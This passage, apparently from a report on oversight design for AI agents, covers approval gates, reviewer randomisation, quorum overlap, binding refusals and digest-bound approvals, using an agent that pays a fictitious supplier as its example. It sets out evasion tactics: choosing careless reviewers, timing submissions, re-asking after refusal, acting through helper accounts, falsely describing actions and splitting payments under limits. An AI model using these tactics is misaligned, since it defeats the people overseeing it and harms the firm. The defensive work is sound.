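This is strong protection against a bribed pair, but it depends on the other eight reviewers refusing when the gate picks them. If all ten would approve every well-made request, the purchase is approved in all 185 million possible draws, so random selection adds no protection.

### What the agent gains by choosing

Random selection helps when honest reviewers differ in how careful they are. Suppose five of ten reviewers would always approve a certain faulty receipt, and each of the other five would refuse it half the time. An agent that knows this can send the receipt to two of the careless reviewers, and neither will refuse it. If the pair is chosen at random, at least one reviewer refuses 44% of the time. An agent may also favor careless reviewers without intending to evade review. If it has learned to finish tasks quickly,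 it may choose the reviewers who approve fastest, and they may also be the ones who read least.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar choice, because they hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, half of which had their auditors assigned at random. At the other plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

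Random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues also paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, had an independent agency repeat a random sample of the readings, and in the second year tied pay to accuracy. They could not separate the effects of these changes. The auditors could also check the facts by taking a measurement, which a reviewer who gets only a receipt form cannot do. The repeated readings may be the most useful part for the purchasing firm to copy. If it sent someone to the warehouse to check a random fifth of all receipts, it would have a 20% chance of finding that the fictitious goods had never arrived, regardless of who had approved the form.

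A plain random draw also ignores what people know, so it might send the bank details to a warehouse worker. Academic conferences likewise need reviewers who know the subject, but some reviewers have made deals with authors. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that lets organizers cap the probability of each pairing, then finds the lottery with the best expected match between reviewers and papers. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine learning conference, capping every pairing at 50% still achieved 90.8% of the best possible match. The method can also keep close associates from reviewing the same paper. It would suit the purchasing firm too, although the firm's reviewers each see only one step of the task rather than the whole, as conference reviewers do.

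### Choosing the day instead of the reviewer

Under a fixed rota, the agent can't choose its reviewers directly, but it may be able to choose when to submit each step. Suppose the firm divides its ten reviewers into five pairs and puts one pair on duty each weekday. If the agent submits all five steps on Monday, the same two reviewers see all of them, whereas if it submits one step a day, each of the ten reviewers sees only one.

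The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests to monitor suspected foreign agents, has 11 judges who take weekly turns on duty. The government must normally submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. To prevent "judge shopping", the court's staff do not reveal who will be on duty in a given week until the Friday before, after the drafts are due.

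Hiding the names would stop the purchasing agent from waiting for a lenient reviewer. The agent could still spread its requests over the week, because the daily change of pairs would still be predictable. The court notes that several judges often review applications about one target during long surveillance. The firm could stop the agent from splitting a purchase between pairs by having the pair that first receives the purchase review it to the end.

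### How many reviewers guarantee an overlap

The firm could also require so many approvals at each step that some people must see several steps, even if the agent chooses everyone. Suppose $k$ of the firm's $n$ reviewers approve each step, and let $A$ and $B$ be the groups who approve two of the steps. Together they contain at most $n$ different people, so

$$|A\cap B| = 2k-|A\cup B|\ \ge\ 2k-n.$$

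For more than two steps, it is easier to count the people left out. Each step leaves out $n-k$ reviewers, so $m$ steps leave out at most $m(n-k)$ different people. Everyone else approves every step, which means that at least

$$n-m(n-k)$$

people see the whole task. This number is positive exactly when

$$k>n\left(1-\frac1m\right).$$

With ten reviewers, any two steps are certain to share a reviewer only if at least six people approve each step. To guarantee that someone sees all five steps, each step needs nine approvals. Eight is too few, because the agent can leave out a different pair of reviewers at each step, so that each reviewer sees only four steps. With nine approvals per step, at least five people see everything, but the purchase needs 45 approvals instead of ten.

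If the gate draws two people at random for each step, the overlap is a matter of luck:

| Steps seen by the same person | Chance that at least one reviewer sees this many |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 99.9% |
| 3 or more | 51% |
| 4 or more | 7% |
| All 5 | 0.3% |

Random selection therefore gives honest reviewers some help in catching fraud, since at least one of them nearly always gets two steps to compare. But the fraud may show only when someone compares the new supplier's record with the receipt, and the chance that at least one reviewer gets both is 38%. That reviewer must then remember the record and see why it matters. Doubling the approvals to four per step raises the chance that anyone sees all five steps to only about 10%.

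### Quorums

Designers of distributed systems use the same overlap formula. They keep copies of data on several servers so that the data survives if some servers fail. A computer saving new data waits until a group of servers, called a quorum, has stored it, and a computer reading the data later also contacts a quorum. If every two quorums share a server, the computer reading the data always reaches at least one server with the latest version. With ten servers and quorums of equal size, each quorum needs six servers, just as each step needs six reviewers.

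Large quorums have a cost, because the system stops when too few servers are running to form one. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a cheaper alternative, in which the system draws smaller quorums at random and accepts a small risk that two of them don't overlap. If each contains $q$ of $n$ servers, that risk is at most

$$e^{-q^2/n}.$$

Two quorums drawn from 100 servers are certain to overlap if each has 51 members, but two random quorums of 20 have less than a 2% chance of sharing no member. Small groups overlap much less often. With ten reviewers and two per step, two random groups have a 62% chance of sharing no one, against an upper bound of 67%. These figures assume that the system draws the groups independently. If the agent chose them, it could avoid an overlap every time.

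The shared server is useful because it returns what it stored earlier, but a shared reviewer may have forgotten the earlier request or approved it without taking in the detail that now matters.

### Asking again after a refusal

These calculations treat a refusal as final. Suppose instead that the agent can take a refused request to someone else. Let each of the ten reviewers independently refuse a certain bad request with probability 0.9. A gate that needs one approval and asks one person lets the request through 10% of the time. If the agent may ask all ten, the chance that at least one approves is

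$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

The firm's gates need two approvals, which helps. One pair approves the request 1% of the time, but an agent that can collect approvals from all ten reviewers gets at least two 26% of the time. The 26% figure assumes that reviewers decide independently. If they all notice the same flaw, the agent would succeed less often, and if it learns from each refusal and rewrites the request, it would succeed more often. Random selection doesn't protect against this, and a gate that draws a new pair after every refusal gives the agent another try.

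A refusal therefore has to bind later requests. The surveillance court's founding statute, 50 U.S.C. 1803 (reproduced on OpenJurist), bars any judge of the court from hearing the same application for electronic surveillance that another judge has denied, except when the judges sit together as a full court.

Ordinary US courts have disagreed about whether search warrants need a similar rule. In March 2024, a magistrate judge in California refused prosecutors a warrant to search a defendant's phone. Less than a week later, they had moved the phone to Washington, D.C., and filed a substantially similar application there. According to the *In re* opinion on FindLaw, Magistrate Judge G. Michael Harvey denied it that May and told the government to ask the first judge to reconsider or to seek review of the first refusal. The prosecutors had relied on *United States v. Pace*, a 1990 appeals court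 ruling that the test is whether the judge was neutral and had sufficient grounds, regardless of how many judges the government had asked.

The reasoning in *Pace* has some merit, because a sound request does not become unsound when somebody wrongly refuses it. The appeals court also reasoned that if the second judge was wrong, a reviewing court could exclude the evidence later. Harvey doubted that this would deter anyone, since the exclusion rule has many exceptions. The opinion describes one case in which prosecutors and police needed four attempts before three judges to get a warrant, and an appeals court still let them use the evidence. Harvey's answer to how many attempts are too many was "once is enough". The argument for a binding refusal is even stronger in purchasing, because the firm may be unable to recover the money.

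The firm also has to define what counts as the same request. The agent could change the invoice from $9,600 to $9,500, reword the description or have a helper agent submit it. According to CustomsMobile's *Repetitious or conflicting applications*, a US rule on radio licenses makes a refused applicant wait 12 months before submitting a "like" application for the same kind of service in substantially the same area. It also covers successors and anyone who applies on behalf of the original parties. The firm could similarly attach a refusal to the supplier and bank account, and apply it to every agent working on the purchase.

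A bar that broad would be excessive if the reviewer had only noticed a typing error. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests from AI agents. They recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Reviewers could specify at the gate which kind of rejection they mean. A corrected invoice would go back to the same reviewer, while a doubt about whether the company exists would block everything connected with that company until a named person resolved the doubt.

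Corrections are common in real review. de Figueiredo (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, found that judges approved over 93% of search warrants on first submission and 98% eventually, so most of the applications that failed at first succeeded later. Some of the police officers presumably supplied missing facts, which a good review process should encourage.

*Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that if Anthropic's coding agent keeps attempting actions that the automated check blocks, the software eventually asks the user. Repeated attempts are a useful warning sign, but escalation helps only if the next reviewer is at least as strict. In Anthropic's test, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did. If the purchasing gate escalates a repeatedly refused request to the finance director, it should include the earlier refusals and their reasons.

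### One reviewer for the whole task

A firm can guarantee that somebody sees all five steps by requiring the same person, a whole-task reviewer, to give one of the approvals at every step. This takes the usual ten approvals instead of 45.

No other arrangement guarantees the same thing while leaving more freedom over who else takes part. Suppose the gate keeps a list of permitted panels, each with $k$ people, and wants any $m$ panels on the list to share a member. *On k-wise intersecting families of vertex sets in perfect matchings* (2013) restates a theorem by the mathematician Peter Frankl, which implies that if $k\le n(1-1/m)$, the list can contain at most

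$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

panels. A list of every panel that includes one fixed person reaches this maximum. For pairs drawn from ten reviewers, the maximum is nine of the 45 possible pairs. With pairs and at least three steps, a fixed person is in fact the only solution. The pairs Dana and Erik, Erik and Farah, and Dana and Farah all overlap two at a time, but nobody belongs to all three.

Having a whole-task reviewer makes a conspiracy somewhat easier than drawing everyone at random does. In the last row of the table, the gate draws the whole-task reviewer once for each purchase and then draws a colleague for each step.

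| How the firm chooses reviewers | Chance that two conspirators give all ten approvals | Steps that one person is sure to see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | Certain, if the agent helps them | 1 |
| Daily rota of fixed pairs | Certain, if they share a day and the agent waits for it | 1 |
| Random pair for each step | 1 in 185 million | 1 |
| Random whole-task reviewer, random colleague for each step | 1 in 295,000 | 5 |

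The figure of 1 in 295,000 understates the risk, though. A corrupt whole-task reviewer doesn't need a corrupt colleague, because the five honest colleagues each see one ordinary-looking step and may well approve it. If one of the ten reviewers is corrupt, the gate has a one in ten chance of putting that person in charge. The agent could raise that chance by abandoning and restarting the purchase whenever the gate chose somebody else. To prevent this, the gate should assign a restarted purchase to the same reviewer.

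An honest whole-task reviewer can also fail, by overlooking the problem or falling ill. A deputy can cover an absence, but must read the earlier steps before approving the next one, or the firm loses the benefit of whole-task review. The firm could guard against oversights by appointing two whole-task reviewers and adding a third person at each step, for 15 approvals in all. A theorem in *On r-wise t-intersecting uniform families* (Frankl and Wang, 2024) implies that this is again the most flexible arrangement. If any five panels of three must have at least two people in common, the list can contain at most eight of the 120 possible panels, and keeping the same two people on every panel reaches that maximum.

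Workload depends on how the firm shares out the role of whole-task reviewer. Suppose it adds 20 suppliers a month, which takes 200 approvals from ten employees. If one employee follows every purchase, that person gives 100 approvals and the other nine give about 11 each. If the ten take turns, one purchase at a time, everyone gives about 20, the same as when they shared the approvals evenly without a whole-task reviewer.

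The number of approvals understates the whole-task reviewer's effort, however, because that reviewer has to relate each request to the earlier ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who approve an agent's actions must keep track of its plan, its current state and everything it has already done, and that current interfaces are not designed to help them remember all this. A better display may help. In the user study in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw an agent's finished work laid out as a workflow recalled 94% of its major steps, significantly more than those who did not. In one task, the workflow also revealed a missing connection between two steps that was hard to detect from the final output.

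The whole-task reviewer also needs time. In de Figueiredo's study, the median warrant review took three minutes, and one warrant in ten was approved in a minute or less. De Figueiredo concludes that judges did not read many warrants carefully or in full. Members of Utah's judiciary dispute the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). But a single judge with the complete application can clearly still rush the review.

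Judges at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court get more help than judges who review ordinary warrants. A staff lawyer questions the government about each draft application and gives the judge a written analysis of its weaknesses. The court reports that it received 637 applications for surveillance or search orders in 2023 and 2024, denied 29 orders at least in part and substantially modified another 135. Its cases differ too much from ordinary warrants to show that the staff's help led to more denials and changes. Still, a purchasing firm could give its whole-task reviewer similar help by having a colleague check the supplier without relying on the agent's summary.

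The timing of the review also matters. If the whole-task reviewer sees the purchase only at the end, the supplier already has a record, a bank account and a receipt, and refusing means undoing other people's approvals. Salerno and colleagues describe a study of 48 people who preferred to confirm an agent's work along the way rather than once at the end. That preference doesn't show that they caught more errors. Still, an early look would let the whole-task reviewer ask for evidence while it is easy to get, for example by telling the warehouse to expect a delivery.

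The firm also has to decide how much counts as the whole task. If the agent invents five suppliers and the gate draws a whole-task reviewer for each, the chance that one person gets all five is 1 in 10,000. The firm could instead assign all of each month's new suppliers to one reviewer. That person would see all five together if the agent created them at once, and could consult the previous month's reviewer if the agent spread them over several months.

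## Tying each approval to one agent and one exact action

Static, dynamic and history-based separation all require the gate to identify who is acting and what each person approved. Without this information, a reviewer can't track a whole purchase, and a refusal can't be enforced across requests involving the same supplier. An agent that can appear as two actors can fill both places in a two-person rule, and if an approval for one payment also works for another, the firm can't tell what its reviewers agreed to.

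### Counting actors instead of accounts

Simon and Zurko's principle that duties must be separated between users, not accounts, matters more with AI agents, because one agent may run as several copies, create helper agents, and hold different credentials for email, purchasing and payments. If the firm treats each copy, helper or credential as a separate user, one agent may count as several of the users that static separation requires, and a history keyed to the agent restarts with every new helper.

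Let $\omega(p)$ be the person or agent that account $p$ serves, so that all of an agent's copies, helpers and credentials share one value. Suppose accounts $p_1,\dots,p_m$ have approved a request. If $R$ is the set of human reviewers and $r$ is the person who gave the agent the task, a gate that needs two reviewers should check that

$$\bigl|\{\omega(p_1),\dots,\omega(p_m)\}\cap(R\setminus\{r\})\bigr|\ \ge\ 2.$$

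A reviewer's second login adds nothing to this count, and neither does an approval from another agent.

It isn't always clear which accounts serve the same actor. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that an approval protects an action only if "compromising the agent cannot produce it". By the same reasoning, two accounts belong to one actor if whoever controls the first can make the second approve. An agent and a helper that takes its orders are clearly one actor by this test. Two separately built agents that read the same forged email are a harder case, because neither controls the other but one attacker may control both.

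Names can make the grouping easier. In *L3M*, each helper's name begins with the name of the agent that created it, as in "alice/main/worker", so a gate could treat everything under "alice/main" as one actor. The system also writes the sender's name on every message between agents, which prevents one agent from posing as another. But the system can name only the agents it starts, so if an agent opened an account with an outside service, somebody at the firm would have to link that account to the agent.

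The gate must identify people just as carefully. Kodathala and colleagues recount two cases from an earlier study, *Agents of Chaos*. In one, an agent mistook an outsider for its owner because of a display name. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted a message, but checked it by asking the account that might have been compromised. A "yes" in a chat that the agent can also write to is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer agreed.

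### Agents that approve for one another

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites a warning from the company Kovrr that agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests by passing them to each other. It also cites Microsoft's advice to use several agents where compliance rules require a boundary, such as one agent to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. A second agent may well catch mistakes, but how much it adds depends on how different it is from the first.

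In L3M, a second model reviews the riskiest actions. The reviewer has no tools, so a malicious instruction can't make it do anything except give a bad verdict. By default it is a smaller model than the agent, or the same model if the user has not set up a smaller one. The system consults a person only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange. If both wrongly judge a harmful action safe, the system does not consult a person.

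An automated reviewer can still be useful. In Anthropic's test, software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A firm can add such a reviewer to every gate without counting it toward the required number of human approvals.

### Whether the person who set the task may approve the result

GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, has a coding agent called Copilot. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project may require people to approve. Copilot signs each change so that others can confirm the agent made it, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Under the current rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a change may approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number, so somebody else must approve it too.

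Without this rule, a developer could ask Copilot to write a change and then approve it alone, even though the project requires a second person to approve changes that developers write themselves. The purchasing firm has the same problem if an employee tells the agent to add a supplier and then serves as one of the two reviewers. The formula above removes $r$ because the rule treats the agent's work as partly the requester's own.

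A reasonable argument on the other side is that the requester knows best what the agent was supposed to do, and may be the only person who can see that a fifth invoice has nothing to do with the task. That knowledge helps if the agent has strayed from the task, but not if the requester is dishonest. The firm can guard against both by asking the requester, as well as the two reviewers, to confirm the result.

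GitHub has since introduced an option that may weaken its rule. Administrators can now let Copilot's automated reviewer give an approval that counts like a colleague's (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, GitHub, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the automated reviewer to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub mentions no exception for Copilot's own work in either announcement. In a project that requires one approval, a developer might therefore have Copilot both write and approve a change without involving a second person.

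Copilot also takes some of its review instructions from the proposed version of the project, according to GitHub's user guide. This lets developers test new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets whoever proposes a change alter what Copilot looks for. An administrator who lets Copilot approve changes should probably exclude the instruction files from what it may approve.

### From proposal to payment in seven steps

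Once the gate knows who approved, it needs to establish exactly what they approved. For one of the $9,600 payments in the purchasing example, the process could work like this:

1. Propose. The agent asks to pay a particular invoice.
2. Freeze. The gate fills in every detail, including the amount, the bank account and the current version of the supplier's record, and stores a copy that the agent can't edit.
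3. Digest. The gate computes a short code from the frozen copy.
4. Approve. The gate shows the frozen copy to each reviewer, and records each approval with the code, the reviewer's identity and an expiry time.
5. Re-check. Just before paying, the gate computes the code again from the current details and compares the two.
6. Execute. The gate makes the payment from its own stored copy, using a credential that the agent doesn't have.
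7. Consume. The gate marks the approvals as used, so they can't authorize another payment.

The code in step 3 is a digest. If $a$ is the action and $s$ is the state of everything it depends on, the digest is

$$h=H(\mathrm{canon}(a,s)).$$

The function $\mathrm{canon}$ writes the details in one standard format, so that the same request always produces the same text. $H$ is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same digest. If the action and state at step 5 are $a'$ and $s'$, the gate pays only if

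$$H(\mathrm{canon}(a',s'))=h$$

and the approvals are unused and unexpired. A gate that needs two reviewers must also check that both approved the same digest, because otherwise each might have approved a different version.

Including the state $s$ matters because the same action, worded the same way, can have a different effect when the state changes. For example, "Pay this supplier $9,600" sends the money to a different account if the supplier's bank details change after approval. GitHub handles a similar problem by canceling approvals from both Copilot and human reviewers whenever somebody adds to the proposed change.

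The last three steps must also work as a unit. If the gate made the payment first and marked the approvals as used afterward, two copies of the request arriving together could both pass the check, because the approvals would still be unused. The gate should therefore mark them in the same indivisible operation as the re-check, before any money moves. If the connection to the bank then fails, the gate must be able to retry without paying twice. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) attaches the same identifying key to every attempt so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat, but this works only if that system checks the key.

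Payment systems, including the device that Nash and Poland studied, have used the basic idea for years. European rules for online payments now require a code that is tied to the amount and payee and becomes invalid if either changes.

AI agents often lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits for building agents and could test the link between approval and action in eight. In four of those eight, someone could change the action after a person had approved it. In five toolkits, an approval worked again if someone restored the task to an earlier saved state. None appeared to produce a record that an outsider could use to verify an approval.

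### How much the separated roles and the binding each contribute

Jing built a system with four separate roles and measured the effect of each addition. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate checks them against fixed rules, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the record. Jing compares this with government in imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

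The test has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 117 workable attempts to get a disguised harmful command past the gate, and 31 cases in which somebody alters an approved action or misuses an approval. Jing ran the cases on eight versions of the system, five of which appear below.

| Version | Disguised commands that succeeded, out of 117 | Altered actions and misused approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|
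| Agent acts directly | 115 (98.3%) | Not applicable |
| With a simple rule-based gate | 51 (43.6%) | 2 of 27 |
| With all four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 19 of 31 |
| Also re-checks the exact file before running it | 36 (30.8%) | 28 of 31 |
| Also runs inside a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 28 of 31 |

A sandbox is a restricted area of the computer that limits what a program can change. The complete system stopped 106 more disguised commands than direct execution did. The simple gate accounted for 64 of them, the rest of the four-role design accounted for 15, and the sandbox accounted for 27. So the sandbox provided about a quarter of the improvement, and stopped three quarters of the commands that the four roles had let through.

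The re-check stopped none of the disguised commands, because nobody had altered them after approval. Its benefit appears in the last column, where it stopped nine more cases. A firm that looks only at the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% might credit binding with an improvement that came entirely from something else.

These figures also exclude any benefit from human review. Whenever the gate required approval, Jing counted the action as carried out, as though the agent had approved its own request. That is a sensible worst case for a single agent with nobody watching, but the experiment therefore can't measure how much a reviewer would help. Jing also left out agents that conspire with each other.

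The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 suitable commands against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect, but they were not the ones the model had predicted. The two percentages are therefore so close partly by luck.

The complete system refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The policy gate refused none of them, and all six failed because the sandbox allowed changes in fewer places than the gate's rules did. A firm might therefore avoid some of these refusals by making the two sets of rules match.

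Testing also uncovered four programming errors that nobody had found by reviewing the design. One early version checked the description of an action but not the file it would run. Another let an approval work more than once, and the record of each use looked normal. In a third, the record lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once. With eight programs, it lost up to 31% of entries, until Jing made the programs take turns. A cumulative payment limit based on that record would have missed some payments.

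Jing also tried the simpler alternative of telling a language model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. With three models and no gate, between 90% and 100% of disguised commands would have gone ahead. These figures again count a request for approval as an approval, so they probably exaggerate the danger where a person answers the request.

### What an approval should cover and how long it should last

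Bindschaedler and colleagues start from the credential. When a programmer approves a change and merges it into a project, the programmer's own login usually gives permission for both. An agent may hold the login itself while a person reviews the change somewhere else, and can then act without waiting. They therefore give the credential to one small program, which acts only if four conditions hold:

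1. The task included the approval that its actual sequence of steps required.
2. The decision used the same policy, and the same version of the approval record, as the rest of the task.
3. The thing about to be sent or published is identical to what the reviewer approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
4. Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic approval, has passed its own checks and has a new record.

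The first condition covers more than a digest of the action. If the purchasing firm requires an extra approval for urgent payments, the program checks that a payment on the urgent route received that extra approval, not just an ordinary one.

The evidence so far is about feasibility. The design's check for where approvals are required made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, but the plans covered only three kinds of deliberately inserted fault. The researchers also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 real decisions about software changes, translations and writing suggestions. They did not test whether an agent could get around the program. The design also assumes one decision-maker at each gate, so the purchasing firm would have to extend it to two.

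The same records show why reusing approvals is risky. If the software had reused an earlier decision whenever a writing suggestion came up in an identical context, it would have skipped 72% of the reviews. In about 38% of those cases, the person had decided differently the second time. For software changes, contexts almost never repeated exactly, so reuse would have skipped less than 1% of reviews.

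L3M allows a longer-lasting approval for build scripts, files of commands that turn source code into a working program. A person "blesses" a script, and the system stores a digest of the script, the files it includes and the other scripts it calls. An agent may then run the script any number of times, but any edit cancels the blessing. This suits builds because they are harmless to repeat, but a payment needs an approval that works only once because repeating it could do harm.

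| Design | What the approval covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Jing | The exact file that will run | One use |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The item, the policy, the state of the record and the steps taken | One use in each task |
| Kodathala and colleagues | Every detail of the action | One use, unless the reviewer allows similar actions |
| *L3M*, for build scripts | The script and the files it depends on | Until somebody edits them |

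### Approving a description instead of the action

A digest can match even if the reviewer never saw the action it covers. If the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the reviewer may approve a false description while the gate records the digest of the real action. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway avoids this by building the screen from the frozen request and marking the agent's explanation as untrusted.

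The researchers tested the gateway on 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents. When the agent described its action falsely, the attack succeeded 54% of the time if the reviewer saw only that description, and 3% if the reviewer saw the gateway's screen. The reviewer was a program that compared the screen with the task, so 3% is a best case. A simulated reviewer who believed the agent's explanation did no better with the gateway's screen until the researchers removed the explanation.

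They also used 15 language models as reviewers. In one example, the agent offered to email a report to the user's boss but left out that a stranger would get a copy. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when the gateway's screen listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the models refused 30% of requests based on the description and 98% based on the screen. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the screen, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so these results don't measure how often human reviewers would notice the attacks.

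The option to allow similar actions had mixed effects. It lowered one attack's success rate from 20% to 0% when the simulated reviewer was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the reviewer was careless, because one approval also covered later actions.

### Five correctly approved payments

Now suppose that the purchasing firm gets all of this right. The gate groups every account correctly, each screen shows the true action, and the gate carries out exactly what the reviewers approved, once. The agent splits its task into actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and the reviewers approve the digest of each one. At every re-check,

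$$a_i'=a_i\quad\text{and}\quad s_i'=s_i,$$

because the agent has no reason to change anything after approval. The gate therefore carries out $a_1,\dots,a_n$. By the definition of splitting, those actions together produce the harm.

The five payments to the fictitious supplier have five different digests, since each has its own invoice number. Each approval names the right amount and bank account, and the gate uses it once. None of the digests covers the $48,000 total, because no reviewer received a request for $48,000.

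Kodathala and colleagues found the same gap in a slightly different setting. Their simulated agent split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. This worked in every trial when the gateway had no cumulative limit, and in none when it had one. The gateway's binding was the same in both conditions, and only the limit added the payments together.
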